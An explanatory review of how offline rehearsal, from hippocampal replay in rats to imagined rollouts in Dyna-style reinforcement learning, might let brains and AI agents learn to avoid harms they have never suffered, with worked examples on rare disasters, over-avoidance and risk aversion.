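# Learning to avoid harms by rehearsing them: evidence from brains and what it suggests for training AI agents

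## What offline rehearsal is, and why unexperienced harms are hard to learn

Offline rehearsal means running through an event internally while it is not happening. The brain may recall the event, piece it together from several memories, or make it up. A rat resting after a run through a maze appears to do this, and so does a driver who lies awake picturing a crash on tomorrow's icy road. Neuroscientists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers both study rehearsal, partly because it might fill a gap in trial-and-error learning. To learn from a harm by trial and error, the learner has to suffer it, and some harms leave the learner unable to learn.

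In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts towards the actions that were rewarded. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that a bad choice can destroy the agent or trap it permanently, and that the usual ways of exploring, such as picking an action at random, do nothing to prevent this. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues stated that, without prior knowledge, an agent that learns only from outcomes will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. A catastrophe here means an outcome so bad that an agent should not have to experience it to learn to avoid it.

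Some remedies reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes a growing database of situations and actions that have ended in disaster, which every later version of the agent uses as a blacklist. Other agents can share the list, so one car's rear-end collision can protect a whole fleet, but that collision has to happen before it can be added to the list.

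*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses an example called "Heaven or Hell" to show why a cleverer way of exploring would not help. An agent faces two untried actions, one that brings high reward forever and one that brings low reward forever, and nothing marks which is which. The agent can't rule out either action, because it may be the good one, but trying it could mean low reward forever. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can make up for any error later. Plaut and colleagues instead give the agent a mentor, which it asks for help when its situation is too different from ones it knows. They prove that, under standard assumptions, both the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor and its number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps it takes, so over time it performs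 about as well as the mentor and asks for help less often.

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removed the mentor and let the agent abstain for a safe reward of zero. In this setting, the agent has no safe way to explore if every situation is far from its past experience.

This limits rehearsal too. An agent that imagines both actions in Heaven or Hell gains nothing unless it already knows something that links the imagined Hell to the action that really leads there. Rehearsal could plausibly extend or recombine what a learner already knows about danger, but it can't supply that knowledge.

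### Avoidance is more than fear

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with animals. For much of the twentieth century they explained avoidance through reinforcement, but Robert Bolles objected that in the wild an animal's first encounter with danger may kill it. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews that debate and distinguishes avoidance from escape. Avoidance learning means learning to act so that a harm does not occur. A dog that jumps a barrier when a warning light comes on avoids the shock that would have followed, whereas jumping after the shock has begun is only escape. Avoidance can also mean staying put, as when a rat remains in a bright compartment it dislikes because it was once shocked in the dark one next door.

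The test of whether an animal has learned to avoid a harm is its behavior, because fear and avoidance do not always occur together. In one classic experiment, dogs learned to jump when a buzzer sounded, and the experimenters then played the buzzer repeatedly without any shock. That procedure normally produces extinction, the fading of a learned fear when the cue keeps arriving without the harm. The dogs kept jumping long after the shock device was off. According to a later theory, a dog that always jumps never finds out that standing still has become safe. Over-avoidance, which means avoiding safe situations because one has rehearsed a threat too often or linked it to the wrong cues, is hard to undo for the same reason.

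### Replay, and how researchers read it

The best-studied form of offline rehearsal takes place in the hippocampus, a brain region needed for memory of places and events. It contains neurons called place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one particular spot. Researchers record dozens of these cells while a rat runs along a track to learn each cell's spot. Later, while the rat rests, they work out which position the cells' activity most probably represents in each slice of about ten milliseconds. They count a burst of activity as replay if the successive positions trace a path more cleanly than the same data do with the cells' identities shuffled.

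Genzel, Dragoi and colleagues (2020) distinguish replay from the broader term reactivation in *A consensus statement*. Reactivation is the return of an activity pattern from an earlier experience, more strongly than it appeared before that experience. Replay is reactivation in sequence, as when the cells for the start, middle and end of the track fire in turn during rest. If only the cells for the end fire, that is reactivation but not replay. In AI, replay has a similar meaning: feeding stored experiences back into a learning program. Theories of prioritised replay concern which experiences are most worth re-running.

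Most recorded replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief bursts of synchronised hippocampal activity during sleep, rest or pauses. A replayed run typically lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and is roughly twenty times faster than the real one, according to Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, recorded replay in rats with no ripple present, although researchers have often treated the two as inseparable. Experiments that count or block ripples therefore measure or prevent replay only approximately.

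The name "replay" is a little misleading. Pfeiffer (2018), in *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, notes that the sequences can run backwards, can appear after a single run along a new track, and can join separate experiences into something the animal never did. Replay can even go slightly beyond experience, at least towards food in a place the animal has seen. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe rats whose replay covered a stretch of maze they had seen but never entered, favouring the part that led to food.

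### Learning from outcomes, learning from a model

Rehearsal plays different roles in model-free and model-based learning. Model-free learning gradually estimates the value of actions from the outcomes received, without predicting what the actions will lead to. Model-based learning uses an internal model to predict the consequences of actions, then chooses or learns from those predictions.

The experiment in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* distinguishes model-free from model-based learning. A participant's first choice leads to its usual second stage on 70% of trials and to the other stage on 30%, and each trial ends in pain or no pain. If a choice leads to its less common second stage and pain follows, a model-free learner avoids that choice next time because it was followed by pain. A model-based learner repeats the choice because it usually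 leads away from the stage where the pain occurred.

Human threat responses don't divide neatly into model-free and model-based learning. Stemerding, Gerlicher and colleagues (2026), in *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning*, taught 131 participants across three experiments that one shape on a screen predicted a shock. They then made the shock weaker or impossible and measured the next response, before anyone could learn from the change. In the first experiment, they announced a weaker shock. Sweating in response to the shape fell at once to the level for the safe shape, but the startle reflex stayed raised. In the second, they removed the electrodes without comment. Startle again stayed raised, and the evidence for a drop in sweating was weaker. When they removed the electrodes and also told people that no shock could come, the extra startle to the danger shape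 disappeared on the first trial too. A computational analysis found no reliable difference between the two measures. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*, also note that the evidence for two separate systems has been much less clear for punishment than for reward. It seems safest to use the two terms for ways of learning, without assuming that each has its own brain system.

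The two can also work together. A learner may use its model to generate pretend experience, then update its values from that just as it would from real experience. In AI this model is often a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what an agent will observe next if it takes a given action. A driving system's world model might predict what the cameras will show if the car brakes, and what they will show if it swerves. A chain of such predictions is called an imagined rollout. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* that an agent can work through thousands of imagined scenarios and so needs far fewer real trials. A crash in a rollout does no damage, and the agent can learn from it as long as the model is right about what causes crashes.

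### Planning is not yet learning

A driver who pictures ice on the hill road and takes the valley road instead is planning, because the rehearsal informs the next choice. If the same driver avoids the hill road next winter without picturing anything, the rehearsal may have left a lasting change, which is learning. Genzel and colleagues similarly distinguish retrieval, in which a reactivated memory can guide behaviour immediately, from consolidation, the offline processing that lastingly changes brain networks. They add that retrieval may depict a bad experience the animal should avoid rather than what it is about to do, so replaying a path towards danger does not show that the animal intends to take it.

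Many studies show only planning, or only a correlation between replay and choice. To show learning, an experimenter has to alter the rehearsal and measure behaviour later. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe experiments of both sorts, though with food as the goal. In one, researchers used electrical pulses to interrupt ripples while rats slept after training on an eight-armed maze. These rats learned the food's location more slowly than rats that received pulses outside ripples. In another, researchers interrupted ripples while rats were working through a W-shaped maze. The interruptions impaired performance only at decision points, which looks like planning, although they also slowed learning of the task. Neither experiment can show for certain that the loss of replay caused these effects, because a pulse disturbs everything else the hippocampus does during a ripple.

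### Four degrees of novelty

"Learning to avoid a harm one has never met" covers very different achievements, which can usefully be sorted by how much of the harm is new.

1. **A known harm in its known place.** A rat that received a shock at the end of a track keeps away from that end.
2. **A known harm by a new route, or in a new place.** The same rat, set down at an unfamiliar entrance, refuses a passage that leads to the shock zone. Or it comes to avoid a second place that it has linked to the shock without ever receiving one there.
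3. **A harm known only from description or observation.** A child who has never been near an angry dog stays away from one after hearing that dogs bite.
4. **A harm of a new kind.** Someone who knows only fires and falls keeps out of a room full of odourless gas, having worked out from other knowledge that it could suffocate.

Only the last of these comes close to what people usually hope for when they talk about preparing for unprecedented disasters. It is also the hardest to test, because an experimenter has to know the subject's history well enough to say that nothing in it resembled the harm.

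Avoidance in a new setting isn't by itself evidence of rehearsal, either. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first learned to sort arbitrary stimuli into two groups. A shock then followed one member of one group. Participants later pressed a button to avoid shocks when they saw other members of that group, even though no shock had ever followed those members. They may have rehearsed something in between, but rehearsal isn't needed to explain the result. Cameron, Schlund and Dymond (2015) point out in *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* that fear and avoidance can also spread to things that merely look alike.

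### Inborn fears, watching others and being told

Animals and people have other ways to avoid harms they have never suffered, and each is a rival explanation whenever someone credits rehearsal.

Some avoidance is inborn. Krypotos and colleagues cite experiments in which mice and deer avoided the active components of predators' urine without ever having met the predator. When they wrote, nobody had shown a similar effect in humans. Other avoidance has to be learned, but evolution can make some of it easier to learn. People link a shock to a spider more readily than to a flower, and rats learn to run from a threat far faster than they learn to avoid it by moving their tails. So if a lab-reared mouse flees a predator's smell after a night's sleep, we can't conclude that it learned to do so while asleep.

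People can also learn about harms by watching others. *Watch and Learn* reports that most early threat learning in humans is indirect, through observation or speech. In an online experiment, Mueller, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans*, had 89 people watch a video of someone else receiving an unpleasant stimulus after one cue and not after another. The next day, after a reminder, the participants steered a marker across a grid with two doors, each bearing one of the cues. Using the safe door made the shortest route one step longer. On the first trial, 52% used only the safe door and 32% used only the threatening one. Thirteen people avoided the threatening door on all twenty trials, and six never avoided it. Because the detour was so short, this is weak evidence about serious choices, but these people acted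 on a threat they had only seen happen to someone else. Those who found the threatening cue more uncomfortable avoided it more, but fear ratings did not reliably predict avoidance, which is another reason to measure behaviour.

People can also learn about harms by being told about them. According to *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*, children learn to fear germs by hearing that germs exist and seeing others avoid them. The review also describes how people can develop strong fears of events they have only imagined. This may support rehearsal, but it concerns fear, and the imagined event usually started from something the person had heard.

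A study can attribute learning to rehearsal only if it holds these routes constant. With animals, experimenters can use a cue with no evolutionary meaning, such as a tone, and keep the subjects away from others that have learned the danger. With people, both groups need the same information about the threat, and only one should rehearse it. If pilots who imagine an engine failure later handle one better than pilots who never heard about it, the information alone may explain the difference. This problem is especially serious for threat simulation theory, which holds that dreaming evolved as practice for danger, because dreamers have also spent their lives hearing about dangers.

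Instruction and rehearsal also overlap. Someone who hears that a dog bites may picture the bite, and picturing it may be part of how they learn from the warning. If so, comparing instruction with rehearsal would be less useful than comparing people who received the same warning but rehearsed it different amounts afterwards.

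## Theory: which threats to rehearse and how often

A learner that can imagine events has to choose which ones to imagine, because it can't rehearse every possible mishap and each rehearsal may change its later choices, sometimes for the worse. Most of the theories below build on Dyna, a design for learning programs that Richard Sutton published around 1990.

### Dyna: one update for real and imagined events

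A Dyna agent keeps a value for each action in each situation, along with a model that predicts what each action leads to. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, describes a loop that runs roughly like this:

1. The agent acts in the real world and observes the reward and the situation that follows.
2. It updates the value of that action.
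3. It updates the model with what happened.
4. It picks a situation and an action to imagine, and the model supplies a reward and a next situation.
5. It updates the value of the imagined action with the formula it used in step 2. It repeats steps 4 and 5 a set number of times before acting again.

In the version named Dyna-Q, the formula is:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [r + γ e(y) − Q(x, a)]

Here Q(x, a) is the agent's estimate of the value of action a in situation x, r is the reward, y is the situation that follows, and e(y) is the value of the best action available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and β sets how far one event moves the estimate. The formula is the same whether r and y came from the world or from the model, so an imagined injury lowers an action's value just as a real one would.

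This lets an agent learn to avoid places where it was never harmed. Suppose an agent once walked from a hall into a narrow passage unharmed. Later it enters the passage by another door, can't turn round, and gets a shock at the far end. Trial and error alone lowers the value of the last step. An agent that rehearses can join the two memories and learn to avoid the hall door as well, even though it was never shocked after using that door. This is a known harm by a new route, the second of the four degrees of novelty.

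Sutton's own test used rewards. His agent had to find a goal in a 6-by-9 maze. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, an agent without rehearsal had learned only the final step before the goal, while the rehearsing agent had worked out much of the route.

In the same experiments, as in Heaven or Hell, rehearsal could not reveal a danger that the model left out. Sutton let the Dyna-Q agents imagine actions they had never tried, but by default the model predicted that these actions would earn no reward and have no effect.

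Models also go out of date. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* presents Dyna's ability to plan with "ofttimes incorrect" models as a strength, and when Sutton blocked a familiar path, the Dyna-Q agents found another. When he instead opened a shortcut, the only agent to find it was one that received a bonus for actions it had not tried in a long time. The bonus led it to retry those actions, which would be dangerous if one of them were lethal.

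### Gain times need

Sutton's agents chose at random what to imagine. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a better rule in 2018, and *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) extends it. The rule ranks each possible rehearsal by how much extra reward the agent can expect from the resulting change in its behaviour. This extra reward is the product of two terms, gain and need.

Gain is the improvement per visit to the situation in question:

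Gain = Σ [π_new(a) − π_old(a)] × Q_new(a), summed over the available actions

π_old(a) and π_new(a) are the probabilities of choosing action a before and after the rehearsal, and Q_new(a) is the action's updated value. If the rehearsal leaves the choice unchanged, the gain is zero, however vivid or terrible the imagined event. Need is the number of times the agent expects to be in that situation in future, with later visits counting for less.

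Suppose a driver chooses each day between two routes. The short route is worth 1 if the trip goes well, but with probability *p* it ends in a disaster worth −200. The long route is always worth 0.5. If *p* is 0.01, the short route is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 on average, so the driver should take the long one. But there is about a 60% chance that 50 trips on the short route will pass without disaster, and a driver who has learned only from those trips will value the route at 1.

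Suppose rehearsal corrects the short route's estimated value to −1.01. The driver switches routes and gains 0.5 − (−1.01) = 1.51 on every later trip. Rehearsing the disaster again gains nothing, because the driver already makes the right choice. If *p* is 0.001, the short route is worth 0.799, which is less than the driver thought but still more than 0.5. The driver keeps taking it, so even the first rehearsal gains nothing.

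The rule therefore favours rehearsing a threat when a better response is available and the choice will come up again, and it predicts that rehearsal declines once the lesson has been learned. Someone who has to take the short route anyway gains nothing from picturing the crash. In simulation, an agent that follows the rule starts to replay the end of a track after receiving a shock there, because staying away is better than going back.

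Need also differs between rehearsing how to avoid a danger and rehearsing how to respond once it happens. The driver chooses a route every day, so that choice has high need. The driver has to respond to brake failure on perhaps one trip in a thousand. If rehearsing the right response would save 150 when the brakes fail, it is worth 150 × 0.001, or 0.15 per trip. That is a tenth of the value of learning to take the other route when *p* is 0.01, but it may still be worth the time, especially if no other route exists.

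The 2018 theory assumes that the agent already knows its environment completely, which severely limits its use for unfamiliar harms. Antonov and Dayan try to relax this assumption with an agent that rehearses over its own uncertain beliefs. In their simplest case, one option is known to give a reward 51% of the time, while the agent's best guess for the other is 50%, with wide uncertainty. The original rule favours the known option, but the extended rule favours rehearsing the uncertain one, since trying it might reveal something better. The number of possible future beliefs grows exponentially with each step, so the agent looks only a few steps ahead.

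This is progress, but a disappointing result in their example means missing only one reward, and the agent can still imagine only outcomes to which it assigns some probability.

### How often to imagine the disaster

Disasters are rare, so a driver who imagines them only as often as they happen will often rehearse none, just as many real trips pass without one. If *p* is 0.01, 50 imagined trips contain no disaster about 60% of the time. The obvious remedy is to imagine disaster more often than it happens. If each imagined trip has a 20% chance of disaster, the chance that 50 trips contain none is about one in 70,000.

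The value update wrongly treats imagined frequencies as real ones, so the average over these rehearsals is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 200 = −39.2. At *p* = 0.01, the driver rightly avoids the route but greatly overestimates the danger. At *p* = 0.001, the average is still −39.2, so the driver avoids a route worth taking.

| True chance of disaster | True value of the short route | Value after uncorrected rehearsal | Better route |
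|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.01 | −39.2 | Long |
| 0.0025 | about 0.5 | −39.2 | Nearly tied |
| 0.001 | 0.799 | −39.2 | Short |

This is over-avoidance, and it comes from the rehearsal schedule alone. The driver can develop it without a bad experience or a wrong belief about how often disasters happen.

The standard statistical correction is to multiply each sample by its true probability divided by its sampling probability. An imagined disaster gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05, and an imagined safe trip gets 0.99 / 0.8 = 1.2375. The average becomes 0.2 × 0.05 × (−200) + 0.8 × 1.2375 × 1, which is −1.01 again. In Dyna, each imagined disaster would then move the value only a twentieth as far as usual. The driver can then rehearse disasters often and still judge the route correctly.

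The correction requires knowing the true *p*, though, and the learner seldom knows it for rare disasters. The two routes tie when *p* is about 0.0025, or one disaster in 400 trips. If the true chance is 0.004, the short route is worth 0.196 and the driver should avoid it. But a driver whose model uses a chance of 0.002 will value it at 0.598 and take it. Experience would not correct this estimate quickly, because the driver has a 30% chance of completing 300 trips without a disaster. More rehearsal doesn't help either, since every imagined trip comes from the same mistaken model.

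Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argued in 2018 that some overemphasis on extreme events is rational. People often have time to consider only a few possible outcomes before they decide. The best way to choose those few, they argued, is to sample outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by their distance from the average, and then reweight them. This could explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen and give them too much weight in decisions.

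For two outcomes, as in the driver's case, that rule always means imagining the disaster half the time. Suppose the driver has time for only two imagined trips and divides by the total weight, as the method requires. At *p* = 0.01:

- Half the time the two trips are one disaster and one safe arrival, and the weighted average is exactly −1.01.
- A quarter of the time both are disasters, and the estimate is −200.
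- A quarter of the time both are safe, and the estimate is 1.

The driver chooses correctly 75% of the time. If the driver instead imagined two trips at their true frequency, both would be safe 98% of the time, and the driver would take the dangerous route. So oversampling helps a lot when there is little time to think. At *p* = 0.001, however, the oversampling driver is still right 75% of the time, while a driver who imagines trips at their true frequency is right 99.8% of the time. Reweighting removes the bias only when there are many samples. A learner with little time has to accept avoiding some minor risks needlessly in order to catch serious ones.

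### Forgetting gives bad options another chance

People seem to keep rehearsing things they have learned to avoid, although under the gain-times-need rule alone an agent should soon stop. In an experiment by Eldar and colleagues (2020), participants moved between eight images worth different numbers of points, while a scanner picked up signs of which images they were thinking about between turns. Those who planned most flexibly tended to replay moves that had turned out badly, and they were then less likely to repeat those moves.

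*Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* (Antonov, Gagne and colleagues, 2022) explains this by adding forgetting to the rule. The simulated agent chooses by model-free values and retrains those values by rehearsing with its model. Between turns, each value drifts towards the average reward the agent has earned so far. As the agent improves, that average approaches the value of its good options, so those values barely move. The values of bad options drift upwards, and real experience does little to correct them because the agent seldom picks those options. Replaying a bad option restores its low value. Without forgetting, the agent had almost no use for replay after the first few trials.

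This could matter a great deal for threats, because successful avoidance removes the experiences that would reinforce the lesson. A person who has stayed away from a dangerous current for ten years has had no recent reminder of it, and an occasional rehearsal might replace one. However, the worst outcomes in the experiment were low point scores, so applying its results to serious harm is an extrapolation.

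Rehearsal in this model is only as good as the agent's memory of where each action leads, and that memory also fades. Antonov and colleagues fitted the agent to each participant's choices and looked at the 20 people for whom it predicted a measurable amount of replay. They estimated that replay raised the probability of the best choice by 5.11% on average, but made choices worse for two of the 20. Both had very high estimated rates of forgetting for the layout of the task, so replay was training them on a largely incorrect memory of it. These estimates come from a fitted model, and nobody tested them by preventing replay, but they show how an agent can follow a sensible rule for rehearsal and still end up making worse choices.

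### Risk aversion and worry

So far the driver has cared about the average outcome. Many people care more about bad outcomes, and a risk-averse driver might reject the short route even at *p* = 0.001 without being mistaken.

Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan study this with a measure from finance, conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over only the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and smaller values of α mean stronger risk aversion. With *p* = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the worst 5% of trips on the short route consist of all the disasters (0.1% of trips) and some safe trips (4.9%). Their average is (0.001 × (−200) + 0.049 × 1) / 0.05, or −3.02, so a driver with this α takes the long route. Any driver who considers only the worst 40% of outcomes or less will do the same.

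Such preferences seem to be common. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, applied the measure to a widely used task with two successive choices and found that many people's decisions fitted strong risk aversion. They also point out that an agent that recalculates its worst cases at every step may abandon a plan halfway, though nothing unexpected has happened. Consistent versions of the measure avoid this problem, but they can also behave oddly. In a navigation problem in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), an agent becomes more cautious after surviving by luck.

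In *Avoidant behavior and pathological worry as optimal policies and optimal offline planning*, Gagne and Dayan (2020) propose that pathological worry may be optimal offline planning by someone with exaggerated risk preferences. They develop the idea further in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (2022). In the example of the two routes, an ordinary driver gains nothing from rehearsing the disaster at *p* = 0.001, but for the driver with α = 0.05, a rehearsal that lowers the route's value to −3.02 gains 0.5 − (−3.02) = 3.52 per trip.

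It is less clear that this explains worry that lasts for months. Once the driver has switched routes, the gain falls to zero, as before. For the worry to continue, something has to restore the gain, possibly forgetting of the sort that Antonov and colleagues describe.

Fear can also spread when an agent is pessimistic about its own future actions. In Sutton's formula, e(y) is the value of the *best* action in the next situation, so a pit at the end of a corridor doesn't lower the value of entering the corridor if the agent can still turn back. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes a model by Zorowitz and colleagues that weakens the assumption that the agent will take the best action later. The agent expects its later attempts at avoidance to fail, so the pit lowers the value of the corridor, the room before it and the street outside. If such an agent rehearsed, each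 imagined approach to the pit would spread the fear further.

Avoidance can also persist when the learner's learning rule has no flaw. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* reports a model in which every individual follows the optimal learning rule. A substantial minority still become too pessimistic, while very few become too optimistic. This is because a cautious individual, like the dogs that kept jumping, stops collecting the evidence that would correct its pessimism. A more optimistic rule would earn less on average.

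An observer who sees only the avoidance can't easily tell these causes apart. The driver on the long route may overestimate *p*, may have rehearsed too many crashes without correction, or may simply dislike large losses. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* describes the same problem in mice, some of which explored only in short, cautious bouts. Pessimistic beliefs about the hazard and aversion to bad outcomes had similar effects on behaviour, and the data could not separate them. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because better information should help a driver who has *p* wrong but will do little for one who knows *p* and dislikes large losses.

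### Simulating the shock zone

Two groups have simulated a rat experiment to test whether replay could produce avoidance. In the real experiment, which the next section describes, rats received shocks at the dark end of a track that was half dark and half light. They later replayed the path towards the shock zone without going there.

In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning*, Diekmann and Cheng (2023) doubt that a brain could compute gain. It would have to try out an update for every stored memory, note how much each one helped, and then carry out only the best, without altering its connections during the trials. Their alternative rule gives each memory a priority equal to its strength multiplied by its closeness to the memory replayed just before. The priority is reduced if the agent has recently replayed that memory.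 Strength depends on reward and on how often the agent has had the experience. In maze tasks, agents using the best version of this rule learned almost as fast as agents using Mattar and Daw's.

For the shock experiment, Diekmann and Cheng built a track of 20 positions with the shock zone in the last two. The agent ran 30 laps, and they scaled the strength of its memories to the time that real rats had spent in the light and dark halves. The agent then received one shock and ran nine trials in the light half. Its replays mostly ran into the dark half and reached the shock zone, because the rats had spent so much time in the dark beforehand. Training on these replays taught the agent to turn away from the shock. In the first five trials this avoidance appeared only in the dark half, and in the next five it spread to the light half.

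In *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023) used a network of simulated hippocampal neurons that learns which places tend to follow which. They compared agents with and without replay after a shock. Agents that replayed the path to the shock zone whenever they reached the middle of the track largely stayed out of the dark half. Agents without replay kept visiting much of the dark half as often as the light half. Giving them twice as many learning updates did not change their behaviour, so the benefit came from the content of the replay rather than from extra practice.

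Both simulations show that this sort of replay is enough to produce avoidance in this sort of learner, but they can't show that rats learn this way. Bono and colleagues wrote the replays into the program, so their simulation doesn't explain why a rat would replay that path, and they note that a rat planning with a model could produce the same data. Unlike the real rats, their agent didn't linger at the middle of the track. In both simulations, the agent had already received a shock in the place it learned to avoid, so neither one deals with a harm the agent had never experienced.

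The models also differ on why replay moves towards the shock zone. Under Mattar and Daw's rule, it does so because avoiding the zone is valuable. In Diekmann and Cheng's model, earlier familiarity with the zone is enough. The original experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the rats were already familiar with the dark half when they were shocked there. A better test would be to shock a rat on its first visit to a place. Mattar and Daw's rule predicts plenty of replay towards that place, as long as the rat might otherwise go back, while Diekmann and Cheng's model predicts much less.

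## Recordings from rats facing shocks and robot predators

*Hippocampal awake replay in fear memory retrieval* (Wu, Haggerty and colleagues, 2017) reports the shock experiment behind those two simulations. Four rats explored a 225 cm track in three phases, as Diekmann and Cheng note, before Wu and colleagues gave them two mild shocks at its dark end. Back on the track later, the rats would head towards the shock zone, stop, and turn round before reaching it. They did this 37 times in all.

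The researchers detected 0.13 replays per second before those turns, against 0.05 before the turns they used for comparison. According to Pfeiffer, the replays reliably traced a path into the shock zone just before the rat turned away from it, so replay can inform behaviour without the animal having to follow the replayed path.

Replaying the path to the shock may not be what made the rats turn. If replays came at random at 0.13 per second, about half of all five-second pauses would contain none, so either the method missed many replays or the rats could turn without one. Fear may also have caused both the extra replay and the turn.

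Wu and colleagues found that lesions of the hippocampus impaired avoidance of the shock zone. *An alternative inhibitory avoidance task for studying hippocampus-dependent spatial aversive memory* (2026) reports a similar result in mice. The mice had learned to avoid a short path to food because of air puffs, and suppressing hippocampal activity impaired their memory of this six hours later. So this kind of avoidance needs the hippocampus. These results don't show whether it needs replay, because a lesion also damages the animal's map of the track, and a rat that doesn't know where it is can't avoid the shock zone.

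### A robot that sometimes attacks

In *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach* (Calvin, Erickson and colleagues, 2025), six rats earned all their food for the day in one hour by running between a feeder in their nest and another at the far end of a track. To reach the far feeder, they had to pass a robot with pincer-like jaws and a stinger-like tail, so the food gave them a reason to keep returning to the danger.

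For the first two days of recording, the robot was absent and a wall closed off its bay. For the next two, it was present but did not move. On the last four days, it did not attack for the first 15 laps, then had a one-in-five chance of attacking on each outward lap. In an attack, the robot screeched, surged forward and moved its jaws and tail when the rat crossed an unmarked line.

After the first attacks, the rats stayed longer in the nest and paused more on the way out. They also made more "mid-track aborts", setting off for the far feeder but returning to the nest although the robot had not moved. They did not pause or turn around more often on the way back, when the robot never attacked. By the last two days, the rats were running about as many laps as before and no longer lingered in the nest, though they still aborted more often than on the empty track.

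The first attack also changed the place cells, some of which began to fire in the stretch between the attack line and the robot. In earlier fear-conditioning experiments, new place fields had appeared where the animal was when the shock came. Here the biggest change was beyond where the rat had been attacked, at the edge of the robot's own area, where the danger came from. The arrival of a strange object can't explain this change, because it did not happen on the two days when the robot stood there without attacking.

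That may not hold for every threat. Blair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal place cell remapping occurs with memory storage of aversive experiences*, imaged place cells in rats that were shocked once or twice midway along a short path to food. The cells changed their firing more in rats that remembered the shock than in rats given scopolamine, a drug that blocked the memory. But the place fields did not move towards or away from the shocked spot. Blair and colleagues compared activity from before the shock with activity from after the avoidance had faded, so they could have missed a short-lived shift. It may also matter that rats can see a robot, whereas nothing marked the electrified bars.

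### The same spikes read with two maps

The activity most relevant to offline rehearsal occurred while the rats sat in the nest, away from the robot. Calvin and colleagues looked at brief bursts of synchronised firing during this time. The positions decoded from these bursts, which coincide with most sharp-wave ripples, included the robot's location more often after an attack. This may mean the rats were brooding over the robot, though a closer analysis makes that less clear.

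Decoding relies on a formula that Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), in *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, set out in full:

P(x | spikes) ∝ [∏ fᵢ(x)^sᵢ] × exp(−τ Σ fᵢ(x))

Here fᵢ(x) is the rate at which cell i usually fires when the rat is at place x, sᵢ is the number of spikes from that cell, and τ is the length of the time window, 20 milliseconds in their study. The rates fᵢ(x) together form the map, which researchers measure while the rat is running, and the spikes come from the burst. Suppose a cell usually fires ten times a second at the feeder and once a second at the robot. A single spike then favours the feeder by about eight to one. If the two rates swap after an attack, a single spike favours the robot by the same odds.

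Calvin and colleagues therefore decoded the bursts twice, once with the map from before the day's first attack and once with the map from after it. The robot's location appeared more often with the later map, but this increase disappeared with the earlier one. The later map also showed more of the robot's location in bursts from before the attack, when the rats could not have known it was coming. The feeder's location showed the opposite pattern, appearing less often with the later map and more often with the earlier one. Bursts did not become reliably more frequent. The rats' cells still fired in much the same combinations, but the places where they fired as the rat ran past the robot had changed.

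Calvin and colleagues suggest that this could be a mechanism for worry, because once more cells represent the robot, even random bursts will evoke it more often. The idea is plausible, and it would mean that a single bad experience can change what the rat rehearses without any process that selects threats. But it assumes that the later map is the right one for a rat sitting in its nest, which can't be confirmed from the spikes alone.

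"Before the attack" means before the first attack *of that day*, so from the second attack day onwards the rats had already experienced the robot's attacks. For rats that had never been attacked, the best evidence comes from the two days with a motionless robot, when bursts in the nest already represented the robot's location more than on days with no robot. This is probably because the robot was a new object, since earlier studies had found that new objects on a track can produce new place fields. The rats showed little sign of seeing the robot as a danger, and paused less often on the track than they had without it, so the bursts are weak evidence that they were rehearsing a danger they had not yet met.

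### Looking ahead on the track

When the rats turned back on the track, the hippocampus was in a different state. While a rat moves, its hippocampal activity rises and falls six to ten times a second, which is called the theta rhythm. The place cells represent the rat's position in one part of each cycle and tend to represent places ahead of it in the other. In the half second before a rat turned back, the "ahead" part represented the robot and the attack line more than it did on other laps when rats were at the same spot and facing the same way. It still represented both after the rat had begun to turn, although they were now behind it. During pauses on the way out, the activity represented both the robot and the far feeder more than usual.

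Calvin and colleagues saw no ripples around the aborts, so this is not replay in the usual sense. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (2026) also treats the paths represented during movement as separate from replay, though it raises the possibility that they shape later replay. This is also a poor example of offline rehearsal, because the rat is looking ahead to a robot further down the track it is already on, rather than rehearsing the encounter beforehand.

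The experimental results also conflict on when the hippocampus represents danger. Wu and colleagues found the path to the shock zone in replay but not within theta cycles. Dvorak and colleagues, cited by Calvin and colleagues, had found brief jumps to a danger zone in the "ahead" part of theta.

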